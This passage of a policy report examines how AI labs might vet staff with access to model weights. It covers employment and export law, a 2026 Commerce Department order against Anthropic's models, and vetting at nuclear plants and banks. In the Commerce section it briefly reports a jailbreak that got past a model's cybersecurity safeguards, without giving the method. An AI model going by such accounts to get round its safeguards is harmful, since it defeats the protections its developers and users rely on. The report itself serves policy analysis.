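A list of rival states would also miss many spies. Saudi Arabia is an American partner and would probably not be on it. Yet in 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he had passed on private information about its critics in return for hundreds of thousands of dollars. If the accusations against Abdulrahman Alfozan are true, the list would have missed him too.

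A rule excluding foreign nationals would also let naturalised citizens through. The 2008 edition of Herbig's research found that American spies since 1990 were more likely than earlier ones to be naturalised and to have foreign ties, although 65% were native-born, according to the Federation of American Scientists. History News Network's *A Spy's Motivation* reports that divided loyalty was the only or main motive in about half of the cases since 1990, up from fewer than one in five before. The 2017 edition of Herbig's research put that share lower. These figures cover US citizens, so they are better evidence for looking closely at foreign ties than for excluding foreign nationals.

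Exclusion may also make people less honest. Jing has more reason to report a call from a Chinese official if she knows that reporting it will get her help than if she expects to lose her job. If she keeps quiet, the lab may lose its best chance of learning that someone is pressuring her.

The Justice Department's China Initiative shows how a focus on one country can go wrong. From 2018 to 2022, prosecutors pursued theft for China's benefit but also charged academics with failing to disclose Chinese affiliations. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that many of the most prominent cases against Chinese researchers in these years collapsed. It also cites a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, in which 42% felt that the US government had racially profiled them.

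The collapsed cases suggest that an undisclosed affiliation is poor evidence of theft, so a lab that finds one should ask the researcher about it before drawing conclusions. The cases don't show that Chinese espionage is rare, and a lab doesn't need proof beyond reasonable doubt to move someone to another project.

### Would researchers leave?

The United States has kept most of the Chinese researchers it already had. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 who had papers at NeurIPS in 2019 and were working at American institutions that year. In 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten were at Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. CSET's earlier paper *Despite recent obstacles, majority of international AI PhDs want to work* similarly reported that more than 80% of international AI PhDs stayed for at least five years.

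But a few departures can matter a lot. One of the ten who went to China, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Two others took leading roles at large technology companies.

The trend among younger researchers is less favourable to the United States. The share of Chinese NeurIPS researchers with graduate degrees from abroad who had returned to China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025, according to The Economist. More Chinese researchers are also staying in China from the start.

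It's hard to say how much of this is a reaction to suspicion. Chinese salaries and laboratories have improved, the pandemic made travel difficult for years, and some people want to be near their families. Visa problems and American policy probably contributed. Purdue University, for instance, withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to China. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* argues that pushing Chinese AI talent out of the country could waste the American lead.

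None of these studies measured the effect of barring Chinese nationals only from jobs that involve handling the weights. It might be small, because few people have those jobs and most researchers don't need them. So a narrow exclusion is easier to defend than its critics sometimes allow, though it still wouldn't detect Anil's debts.

Training methods are harder to restrict than weights because the researchers invent them. Jing would still know her own ideas if the lab kept her off the server that holds the weights. To restrict access to its methods by nationality, the lab would have to stop employing people like her as researchers, and some of them would take what they know to a competitor.

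## What do employment and export-control law allow and require?

US employment law limits how an AI lab can treat people differently by citizenship or national origin and how it can investigate them, while export law sometimes requires the lab to treat them differently. For example, a lab that refuses to let an employee work on its models because she is Chinese may break employment law, but it may break export law if it lets her see a controlled technical file. The two laws conflict less often than many employers think, mainly because the export rules treat green card holders like citizens.

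### Hiring by citizenship or national origin

The Immigration and Nationality Act bars employers with four or more employees from rejecting or dismissing people because of their citizenship status. It protects US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most green card holders. Green card holders can lose this protection if they don't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible. People on temporary work visas are not protected.

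An employer may still reserve a job for citizens when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. A lab can do this for Dana's job on the classified network, because normally only citizens can hold a clearance. It can't do the same for a job managing its commercial weights merely because it would trust citizens more.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating by national origin in hiring, assignments and promotions. In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), the Supreme Court held that Title VII lets an employer require citizenship. But it added that an employer could not use such a rule as a pretext for discriminating by national origin, or accept foreigners of one ancestry and refuse those of another.

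This makes even a narrow rule against nationals of a few rival states legally risky for a private lab. Suppose the lab lets a Canadian on a work visa manage the weights but turns down an equally qualified Chinese applicant on the same visa. The lab could argue that it considered only citizenship, but a court might find that it discriminated by national origin. The federal appeals court that covers California has also read a civil rights law from 1866 as barring discrimination against non-citizens, so a visa holder may be able to sue under that law.

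Title VII has a national security exception, but it applies only when a government security programme, set up under a statute or executive order, imposes a requirement for the job and the person hasn't met it. If the government refuses Dana a clearance, the lab can refuse her the classified job. A lab can't rely on the exception for a vetting programme it designs itself to protect commercial model weights.

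The lab can still ask about foreign contacts, as it would under the substantive-contacts test, but it should ask everyone in the same role. If it questions only staff born in China, it is treating them differently because of their origin. Even if it questions everyone, a policy of rejecting anyone with parents in China would mostly exclude people of Chinese origin, and the lab might have to prove that the job made the policy necessary. It would be in a stronger position if it could cite something specific, such as an undisclosed salary from a Chinese company.

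### Employers that misread the export rules

Some employers have turned non-citizens away because they believed export law required it. In 2021 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid about $37,000 to settle with the Justice Department after restricting 12 mechanic jobs in Florida to US citizens. The company had misunderstood the arms-export rules, which allow green card holders, refugees and people with asylum to do such work without a licence.

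General Motors paid $365,000 in 2023 over how it checked workers' documents. It had combined its export check with every employer's check of a new hire's right to work, and it required green card holders to show an unexpired foreign passport, which the export rules didn't require. A lab can avoid the same mistake by keeping the two checks separate and accepting a green card as proof that someone is not a "foreign person" under those rules.

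The Justice Department also sued SpaceX in 2023, accusing it of citing export law to discourage refugees and people with asylum from applying. SpaceX denied wrongdoing, and the department dropped the case in 2025 before a court ruled on the accusation.

The export regulations should make these disputes rare, because their definition of a foreign person draws on the Immigration and Nationality Act. Anyone the act protects against citizenship discrimination can receive controlled technology in the United States without a deemed-export licence. A lab that has to keep foreign persons away from a technology can therefore comply without rejecting any protected applicant.

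The penalties in these settlements would be trivial for a leading AI lab. Back pay for a rejected researcher might cost more than the penalties, since some of these research jobs pay several hundred thousand dollars a year.

### Background reports and the duty to disclose

Under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer that wants to buy a background report must first tell the applicant so in a separate document and get written permission. Before rejecting anyone because of the report, the employer must give them a copy and a reasonable chance to dispute it.

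California, where most leading labs are headquartered, goes further with its Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA). An employer that uses an outside firm to investigate someone's character, reputation or way of life must describe the nature and scope of the inquiry and get the person's written authorisation. It must also offer them a copy of the report, even if it hires them. Someone who sues individually over a violation can claim at least $10,000.

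Lyons (2026), in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, argued that ICRAA in effect prevents companies from checking employees for foreign influence. Lyons is a former CIA officer who co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps companies counter economic espionage. He objects mainly to the requirement to give candidates a copy of the report, because a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate".

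He has a point. A planted applicant who reads the report learns which of his connections the investigators found and which they missed, and his intelligence service can use that to prepare the next applicant better. The firm may also have spoken to someone who would be in danger if the service identified them.

But the law doesn't ban the check, and government investigators also accept most of its conditions. Clearance applicants consent to the investigation, and the government gives a statement of reasons to those it intends to refuse. When a check finds something ordinary, such as a debt or a forgotten directorship, the copy does little harm and lets an honest applicant correct mistakes. This is useful when an applicant has a common name, such as Wei Zhang, and the searcher may have found a different person.

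A lab can also reduce the problem by using its own investigators, because ICRAA's rules on reports apply to outside firms. If the lab's staff find court records about an applicant, they normally have to give the applicant copies within seven days, but this duty doesn't cover research papers or a foreign company register. Applicants may still be able to see some of this material under a separate California privacy law, which lets people ask large companies what personal information they hold about them. The lab would also have to find and hire the investigators.

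Both the federal act and ICRAA relax their disclosure rules when an employer investigates suspected misconduct. If Google had noticed Linwei Ding's uploads, for example, it could have hired an outside firm to investigate him without warning him first. This exception doesn't cover routine checks, because a lab must already suspect misconduct to use it.

In California, continuous vetting is harder to run than a single check at hiring. A lab that pays a firm to search records every month probably needs to give fresh disclosure and get fresh consent for each report, because the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) applies whenever an employer seeks one. The lab can monitor its own network for bulk copying without asking for consent each time, because this involves no such report, as long as it has told staff about the monitoring.

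California law limits some of the checks a lab can use to vet staff. An employer usually can't ask about criminal convictions until it has made a conditional offer, and it must then consider how the offence relates to the job. The state bars credit checks for most jobs but allows them where an employee has access to trade secrets, so a lab could probably run one on a researcher with that access. It generally can't demand access to an employee's personal social media accounts, though it can read public posts.

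### The polygraph

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring, requesting or suggesting that applicants or current staff take a lie detector test. The government can still test contractors' employees who do certain defence and intelligence work. Dana might therefore take a polygraph for her clearance, but the lab can't give her one for its own purposes.

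An exception lets private employers ask an employee to take a polygraph test when they are investigating a specific loss, including one caused by industrial espionage or sabotage. They can ask only if the employee had access to the property and they reasonably suspect that employee of involvement. They must explain the grounds in writing at least 48 hours before the test, and they can't dismiss someone on the result alone. California law also bars employers from demanding the test and requires them to tell the employee in writing that it is voluntary.

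A lab that found a copy of its weights on a stranger's server might therefore be able to polygraph one or two suspects, but it couldn't test all 30 people with access just to see who reacted. The ban probably doesn't weaken labs' security much, because polygraph screening produces so many false alarms.

### When sharing knowledge counts as an export

Export law applies inside the lab's offices. If an engineer shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in San Francisco, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". Describing the technology in conversation can also count.

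Most of what AI researchers discuss doesn't need an export licence. Export-control rules generally exclude published information, so anyone can read a conference paper on chip design. Unpublished information counts as controlled technology only if someone would need it to develop, produce or use a product that the government controls.

In the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which put the weights of certain advanced closed models under export control for the first time. The Trump administration chose not to enforce the framework. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally removed the control. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) points out that the laws it was based on are still in force,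 so the government could bring it back.

Export controls can apply to a model's output even if they don't apply to the model itself. An earlier Just Security article argued that leading models can probably generate information covered by the arms-export rules or by the Export Administration Regulations, which govern technology with both civilian and military uses. Its examples were code for a missile guidance system and schematics for an advanced radar component. If Jing asks a model how radar works, she will probably get textbook material. If she asks for a detailed design and the model produces a usable one, the lab may have exported it to China.

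The risk is greater inside a lab than outside because staff use models that are more capable and less restricted than the public versions. It is greatest in tests involving weapons information, which Jing's lab keeps her out of. The lab can't always tell beforehand whether a model's answer will be controlled, or under which rules.

### Licences for individual employees

When a job involves controlled technology, the lab can apply for a licence. Just Security explains that each application covers one foreign person and includes a résumé, which officials use to assess the risk that the person will pass the technology on. Officials can make approval conditional on extra safeguards or other terms. Until they decide, the lab has to keep the employee away from the controlled work.

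A 1995 executive order gives agencies up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, though time spent waiting for more information may not count toward that limit. An employee might therefore lose three months or more of useful work. That delay is short compared with the average wait for a Top Secret clearance, but long for AI research.

Chinese nationals are the hardest case because the Export Administration Regulations let nationals of partner countries receive certain controlled technology without a licence but have no comparable exception for China. A lab can still apply for a licence to share that technology with them, but officials would almost certainly refuse a licence to share arms data. A green card would remove the need for either licence, though some Chinese applicants wait many years for one.

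### What a technology control plan contains

Companies in aerospace and chipmaking have managed foreign staff under these rules for decades by writing technology control plans. BIS looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

A lab's chief executive might start by naming someone with the authority to refuse access. That person would list the projects that could involve controlled technology and the employees who are foreign persons, then use locked rooms and account permissions to separate those employees from those projects. The lab would teach staff what they can't discuss with colleagues and periodically check whether they follow the plan.

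AI labs have to change the information security part of export-control compliance. An aerospace company can log who opens a controlled drawing, but a model can produce a new drawing on request, so there may be no file to restrict access to. Just Security recommends logging what employees ask models and what the models answer. The logs may deter misuse, and if a violation occurs, the lab has the records it needs to report it to the government.

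If a lab separates controlled information properly, most employees never need access to it. A plan can therefore reduce the number of licences the lab needs, but it doesn't replace a licence.

### The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic

A technology control plan sorts staff by the technology they need. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order, which led Anthropic to shut off two models worldwide, was much broader because it covered every foreign person, whatever their work.

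According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), the trouble began when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed on to officials a finding by one of the company's researchers. The researcher had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, that worked on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had blocked Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model, from cybersecurity tasks, and officials feared that attackers could now use it for those tasks.

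On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. According to the Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, the letter required the company to apply for an "individually-validated license" before sending Mythos 5 or Fable 5 abroad or giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, including through deemed exports. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties.

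Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company received the letter at 5:21 that afternoon. It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). That was too little time to check customers' nationalities. The foreign-person employees who lost access may have included some who had helped build the models.

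Anthropic and much of the press described the order as covering "foreign national" employees, but the term in the letter was "foreign person". An Anthropic engineer with a green card could therefore probably have kept using the models legally, while a colleague on a work visa could not. Anthropic didn't say how many of its staff were affected.

Lutnick said he worried that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He gave no details of the evidence. Anthropic said the jailbreak it had seen found only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The company had an interest in saying so, and the government didn't publish a technical case to check the claim against.

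Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the exemption covered only Mythos 5. For four days, Anthropic's visa holders could therefore use Mythos 5, which had the stronger cyber abilities, but still needed a licence for the version that Anthropic had restricted.

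Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. Fable 5 became available again the next day with tighter safeguards.

The dispute lasted 18 days. If Anthropic had applied for a licence for each foreign employee on the first evening, the applications could still have been pending when the controls ended, because officials had 90 days to decide. Negotiation restored access faster than licensing might have, but Anthropic could negotiate only because it is important enough for the commerce secretary to deal with it directly.

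### What the dispute left unsettled

Lawyers still disagree about whether the government had the power to do this. It relied partly on a section of the export regulations about military intelligence users in particular countries, yet it applied the requirement to every foreign person worldwide. Mondaq calls that unprecedented and says it would also be the first time the department had controlled an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code.

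It's also unclear whether someone who queries a model on a remote server receives an export. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if the user doesn't receive the underlying technology or code. Congress has been considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought BIS lacked it. An employee who can open the model's source code would have a harder time than a customer arguing that no export occurred, because the deemed-export rule plainly covers code.

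Legion LegalTech, a customer, asked a federal court on 23 June to strike down the order (The Next Web, 2026). The withdrawal a week later may have left the court with little to decide. In August, the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) noted in a letter that the department and Anthropic had negotiated their resolution out of public view.

Other labs therefore have no published standard for when a model will need a licence. Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose the requirement on Anthropic if circumstances change. The November rule deals with remote access to advanced chips and removes the old control on weights, but it doesn't specify when a model will need a licence.

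A lab can prepare for another such letter by keeping an accurate record of which employees are foreign persons and by building the ability to cut off access to one model at a time. It could then obey within an hour or so and keep the rest of its staff working. Employment law allows this because the lab would be following a government order, a defence it would not have if it excluded the same employees on its own initiative.

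### Common vetting steps in California

| Step | Position for a private employer | Main condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm identity, degrees and past jobs | Allowed | An outside firm needs the applicant's written consent |
| Ask whether someone is a foreign person under export law | Allowed | Ask everyone in the role; keep it separate from the right-to-work check |
| Read research papers and search company registers | Allowed | Apply the same search to everyone in the role |
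| Ask about outside jobs, foreign payments and travel | Allowed | Same questions for everyone; don't use the answers as a stand-in for origin |
| Monitor work accounts for bulk copying | Allowed | Tell staff about the monitoring |
| Buy an investigative report from an outside firm | Restricted | Disclosure, written consent and the offer of a copy under ICRAA |
| Run continuous record checks through an outside firm | Restricted | Probably fresh consent for each report |
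| Check criminal convictions | Restricted | Usually only after a conditional offer |
| Check credit history | Restricted | Only for certain jobs, including those with access to trade secrets |
| Demand access to personal social media accounts | Barred | Limited exception for misconduct investigations |
| Polygraph applicants or all staff | Barred | Federal polygraph act |
| Polygraph a suspect after a specific theft | Restricted | Reasonable suspicion, written notice and a voluntary test |
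| Reserve a job for citizens because a law or government contract requires it | Allowed | The legal requirement has to be real |
| Reserve a job for citizens because the weights are valuable | Barred | Citizenship discrimination against protected non-citizens |
| Refuse all nationals of one country | Barred in most cases | Likely national-origin discrimination unless a law requires it |
| Keep a foreign person off controlled technology until a licence arrives | Allowed, and required | Deemed-export rule |

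## How do nuclear plants and financial firms vet their staff?

American nuclear plants and financial firms do most of their own vetting, usually without security clearances. Like AI labs, they employ people who could do great damage without seeing a classified document. But laws specify what these employers must check and give them access to the FBI's criminal records, which a lab can't normally use.

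### Getting into a nuclear plant

Most people who work inside a nuclear plant need "unescorted access", which lets them enter the protected area without someone watching them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, sets the rules for this access in *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 73.56). The rules also cover anyone who could harm the plant's safety or security by computer, even remotely, so a network engineer who never visits the site may need the same vetting as a pipefitter who works there every day.

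Suppose a pipefitter called Marcus applies for the first time. He signs a consent form and discloses his personal history. The plant confirms that his Social Security number is his, reviews his credit history and talks to references outside his family and household. It checks his last three years of work, contacting every employer from the most recent year. If a former employer doesn't answer within three business days, the plant records this and finds another source.

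Marcus also gives his fingerprints. Under the U.S. Code's *Fingerprinting for criminal history record checks*, the plant sends them through the NRC to the Attorney General, whose department includes the FBI, and pays for the check. Searching by fingerprint largely avoids the mistaken matches that come from searching by name, and it can find an arrest recorded under a false name.

Next, Marcus takes a standard psychological test. A psychologist or psychiatrist interviews him if his scores raise concerns or if he is applying for one of the plant's most critical jobs. He also takes a drug and alcohol test under a separate set of rules, Part 26. The plant can test him again at random, and each year it must run at least one random test for every two people covered. Usually, fewer than 1% of tests show a violation.

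A "reviewing official" at the plant makes the decision. The official can refuse Marcus as soon as something disqualifying turns up, but can't approve him until every check is finished, so a first-time applicant can't get anything like an interim clearance.

The regulation sets no overall deadline, and the NRC doesn't seem to publish an average time. But the information collected about Marcus is valid for only 30 days, so a plant that takes much longer than that may have to repeat some of the work. The nuclear check is faster than a Top Secret clearance partly because it covers less. For example, it doesn't require anyone to ask Marcus about foreign contacts.

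### Watching people after they start

Everyone with access has to report colleagues whose behaviour might endanger the plant. Workers learn what to look for, pass an exam and take a refresher about once a year. If a report gives the reviewing official reason to doubt someone, the official must suspend or end that person's access during the investigation. Workers also have to promptly report their own arrests and most court cases, and the official must reconsider their access the same day.

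A nuclear plant repeats criminal and credit checks every five years for most staff and every three years for those in critical jobs. The critical group includes security managers, reactor operators, the administrators of important plant networks and the people who grant access. People in this group also need a new psychological assessment every five years. At least every 31 days, a manager has to reapprove the list of people allowed into each of the plant's most sensitive areas.

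Someone who loses access to a nuclear plant can find out why, add information and ask for a review by managers who weren't involved in the decision. The person stays out of the plant until the review is finished. This protects the plant if the first decision was right, though a contractor may lose a whole job while waiting.

### Letting workers move between plants

A reactor shuts down for refuelling every 18 to 24 months, often for about a month. The plant may then need hundreds of extra workers, sometimes more than a thousand. If it had to vet them all from scratch, the checks could take as long as the job itself.

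*The nuclear employee data system*, an article in a radiation-protection journal, describes an early attempt to solve this with a shared database. A group of power companies paid for a pilot to standardise the minimum information each would accept from the others. The industry came to rely on a similar database, the Personnel Access Data System (PADS). All 104 American nuclear plants were using it by 2010, according to Areva's *Nuclear Measurement plays an important role in Nuclear Power Plant staffing* (2010). Areva ran the database, so it had an interest in describing it as vital, but the number of plants is easy to believe because American plants have to share this information.

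PADS works because plants can trust one another's checks. *NEI 03-01* (2014), a guideline from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, explains that plants using the database sign an agreement to follow common rules. A plant can rely on checks that another plant has done, but it must make sure the other plant met the federal standard and make its own decision about access.

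How much Marcus has to repeat depends on how long ago he last had access, provided he left on good terms:

- **30 days or less:** he gives consent, updates his personal history and proves his identity.
- **31 to 365 days:** he can start before the plant has finished checking his recent employment, which it normally has to do within five business days.
- **More than a year but less than three:** the plant checks his employment since he last had access, and he takes another psychological assessment.
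- **Three years or more:** he starts again.

The database can also keep a worker out. If one plant has refused Marcus access, another can't let him in, even with an escort, until he has gone through the full initial process. A plant that learns something seriously damaging about him must on the same day tell every other plant where he has access.

Marcus could therefore lose work across the industry because of a mistake, so the Code of Federal Regulations includes some protection. If a plant suspends his access only because its own checks are late, it can't tell other plants that it refused him access. Once the checks are finished and find no problems, the plant has to remove anything linking him to the suspension.

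### Foreign workers at nuclear plants

The access rule doesn't require citizenship. A plant has to confirm a foreign worker's immigration status and try to get credit information from the countries where the worker has lived. If it can't get any, it has to document its attempts. The rule requires only a "best effort" on employment history.

A French turbine engineer who arrived last year could therefore get access even though the plant knows little about his earlier life. The fingerprint check would mostly cover American records. Plants also give the FBI's Threat Screening Center, which manages the government's terrorist watchlist, information about people with access. This might identify a known suspect, but a foreign intelligence service would be unlikely to send one.

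An AI lab that copied the nuclear checks would have the same difficulty with many more of its staff.

### What nuclear vetting has missed

In 1979 two trainee operators at the Surry plant in Virginia poured caustic soda onto fresh fuel. They said they wanted to expose poor security. The government later required plants to vet their workers more thoroughly, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened access rules again after the attacks of September 2001.

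Sharif Mobley, an American labourer, still passed the checks and worked for contractors at several plants in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Maryland between 2002 and 2008. Yemeni authorities arrested him in 2010 in a sweep of suspected al-Qaeda members. The NRC said it had no sign that he had harmed a plant. But its inspector general later said that colleagues had heard him make hostile remarks about non-Muslims and hadn't reported them. The shared database had helped him move between plants, and the observation programme had not worked as intended.

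In 2014 someone drained the lubricating oil from a turbine at Belgium's Doel 4 reactor, wrecking the turbine and shutting the reactor down for about four months. Investigators suspected an insider but never publicly identified one. In response, the operator added cameras and required people to enter some areas in pairs. An AI lab could similarly require two people to approve any copying of its weights.

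No insider has caused a major release of radiation at an American nuclear plant. But plants also have guards, locked areas and safety systems, and the public record doesn't show how much vetting has contributed.

### The NRC's plan to do less checking

In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed ending repeat credit checks while keeping the initial check for new applicants. *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) says operating experience suggests that the repeats add little, and argues that criminal-record updates and observation by colleagues identify problems better. The proposal would also stop requiring an annual review from supervisors who see an employee often.

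The proposal would also reduce random drug testing for most employees. Plants could repeat criminal checks less often if they joined a government monitoring service such as the FBI's Rap Back, which sends an alert when new criminal activity appears on the record of someone whose fingerprints are enrolled. A plant could skip psychological assessments and most training in observing colleagues if it showed that no attacker could cause serious damage there.

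The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates that its proposed security changes, which cover much more than vetting, would save the industry between $557 million and about $1 billion over 30 years. NRC chairman Ho Nieh argued in *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* that the old rules reflected past threats and technologies. The Union of Concerned Scientists replied in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the real aim was to save reactor owners money and that the changes would leave plants more vulnerable to attack.

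The NRC's view that credit checks add little is useful to a lab, because regulators rarely admit this about a check. But it is weak evidence about spies. According to the proposal, the threats plants must be able to resist come mainly from non-state actors, not from foreign recruiters who might exploit a researcher's debts.

### Fingerprints and public records in American finance

Financial vetting is mainly meant to stop theft and fraud. Section 17(f)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act requires stockbrokers, exchanges and some other firms to fingerprint their staff for an FBI check. The Securities and Exchange Commission exempts employees who don't sell securities, don't regularly handle money, securities or original records, and don't supervise people who do. A programmer who writes valuable trading software may therefore be exempt, although he could steal something more valuable than a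 clerk could.

A stockbroker also has to register with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates brokerage firms under government supervision. On Form U4, the broker lists ten years of jobs and five years of addresses, and reports matters such as criminal charges, regulators' findings, certain customer complaints and bankruptcies. The firm must check the form's accuracy within 30 days of filing it. It also has 30 days to supply the broker's fingerprints, so the broker can start work before the FBI has answered.

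When a broker leaves, the firm files another form giving the reason. FINRA publishes much of this history on a free website called BrokerCheck, where customers and future employers can look up the broker. Brokers have to report new problems themselves, usually within 30 days. A broker who thinks a former employer's account is false can challenge it in arbitration.

Some findings lead to "statutory disqualification". These include any felony conviction in the past ten years, some lesser convictions and certain regulatory bans. The firm can still ask FINRA for permission to employ the person, usually under close supervision. If FINRA refuses, the applicant can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

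Section 19 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act bars people convicted of crimes involving dishonesty, breach of trust or money laundering from working at an insured bank without the regulator's consent. Congress relaxed the rule in 2022, and many offences more than seven years old no longer count. Another federal law lets banks use FBI records to protect their own security, and an AI lab would want similar access.

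### British certification and references

British banks have to vet staff whose jobs could cause significant harm to the firm or its customers. Under the certification regime, which began in 2016 and later spread to most of the financial industry, the firm must decide at least once a year whether each of these people is still fit for the job. Regulators approve the most senior managers, while the firm vets the rest.

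Before hiring someone for one of these jobs, the firm must ask for references from all employers in the past six years. A former employer in the regulated industry must disclose serious breaches of the conduct rules and any finding that the person was unfit. If it discovers serious misconduct later, it may have to update the reference. It can't agree to withhold this information in a settlement with a departing employee.

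The regulator has generally expected firms to answer a reference request within about six weeks. This is slower than checking a database, but the new employer learns why the person left. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed removing the certification requirement from statute so that regulators could replace it with something less burdensome.

A firm that refuses to certify someone has to give written reasons, but the person can't appeal to the regulator. In *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994), a case about a former insurance salesman, Britain's highest court held that an employer has to take reasonable care when it writes a reference.

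### What financial vetting has missed

The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied the records of American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit more, so the records help to predict further misconduct. But of the advisers who lost their jobs after misconduct, 44% found another in the industry within a year, evidently because many firms saw their records and hired them anyway.

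Records of past misconduct are less useful for identifying a first-time offender. In 2009 Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer at Goldman Sachs, copied source code from its high-speed trading system shortly before leaving for a start-up. Goldman noticed the transfers within weeks. A federal appeals court overturned his first conviction, but New York's highest court later upheld a state conviction. He had no known criminal record, so the check that finance relies on would have found nothing. Goldman's best chance, like Google's in the Linwei Ding case, was to notice the copying while it was happening.

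Criminals can also recruit bank staff who have already passed the hiring checks. When TD Bank pleaded guilty to money-laundering offences in 2024, prosecutors said that five employees had helped criminals move about $39 million to Colombia. They also said that, in a separate scheme, a launderer had given branch staff gift cards worth more than $57,000. The criminals paid far less for the employees' access than it was worth to them, and a state that wanted an AI model could afford to pay much more than they did.

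### How the three systems compare

| | US nuclear plant | US securities firm | British bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The plant's reviewing official | The firm, within FINRA's rules on registration and disqualification | The firm; regulators approve senior managers |
| Records the law opens | FBI criminal records; other plants' results | FBI criminal records; registration and departure forms | Six years of references from past employers |
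| Cost or time | Employer pays; no set deadline, but information expires after 30 days | Small fees; work can start before the FBI answers | Employer pays; references can take about six weeks |
| Re-checks | Criminal and credit every three or five years; constant observation | Mostly self-reporting | Fitness review every year |
| Appeal | Independent review inside the company | FINRA, then the Securities and Exchange Commission; arbitration over departure forms | Written reasons, but no appeal to the regulator |
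| Defence against foreign intelligence | Weak; terrorist watchlist, no required questions about foreign contacts | Very weak | Very weak |

### Why employers follow the rules

A nuclear plant that ignored the access rules could lose its licence, but AI labs that agreed on similar rules among themselves would face no comparable penalty for breaking them. Mitch and colleagues studied how much such penalties matter by comparing seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear power, electricity, chemicals, health records and classified contracts. Their only financial case concerns payment-card data, so it provides little evidence about vetting bank staff.

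They found no single best design and too little public data to tell which regime produced the best security. But the regimes had more gaps when the body in charge lacked legal power, staff or independent ways to check what companies were doing. In the electricity industry, for instance, some companies ignored parts of a voluntary code until 2005, when Congress gave the industry body power to penalise them.

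Companies were also poor judges of their own compliance. American health regulators at first relied mostly on self-assessment, then found widespread failures when they began to audit. The Defense Department let contractors certify their own cybersecurity until a 2019 audit found that some lacked basic protections. A lab that relies on another lab's vetting when it hires someone would therefore need an outsider to confirm that the vetting took place.

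A strict check can weaken security if it takes too long. Mitch and colleagues report that some federal agencies used cloud services without the required security approval because the approval process had fallen behind. Researchers waiting for a vetting decision might similarly borrow a colleague's access.

The chemical-industry case includes one of the few published results from screening. High-risk chemical plants checked staff and visitors against the terrorist watchlist until Congress let the programme's legal authority expire in 2023. The programme identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. This shows that a simple database check can find people whom the government already suspects, but not whether any of the ten planned an attack or how many dangerous people the list missed.

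### What an AI lab could copy

A lab could start by choosing whom to vet as nuclear plants and British banks do, according to how much harm a person could do in the job. It would then include a cloud administrator who can reach the weights from home and might leave out a senior researcher who can't. Without needing anyone's permission, it could also give one official the final decision and refuse access until every check is complete.

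AI labs would need a change in the law to search FBI records. Congress could give them the same access that banks and nuclear plants have. A state could also require fingerprint checks for certain jobs, although the results would normally go to a state agency rather than directly to the lab. If the law also gave labs access to Rap Back, the FBI's notification service, they would hear about new arrests without repeating the search. These checks would help against fraudsters and people with violent histories, but not against someone with a clean record.

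Sharing vetting results between employers would save AI labs far less time than it saves a nuclear plant that needs a thousand contractors for a month. Suppose five labs each have 30 people who can copy the weights, and each year fill a quarter of those jobs with people from one of the other four. That is about 38 hires across the five labs. If a full check takes ten working days and an update takes two, sharing results would save about 300 working days a year, less than the time of two full-time investigators.

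The new employee would still start sooner, which matters if the job is urgent. But a lab would probably learn more from a British-style reference. If an engineer left one lab after it caught her copying files, the next lab would want to know, but today her old employer may prefer to say nothing. A duty to disclose serious, documented breaches would fix this without a central file on every AI researcher. Such a file would attract foreign spies, and background-check law would probably apply to it.

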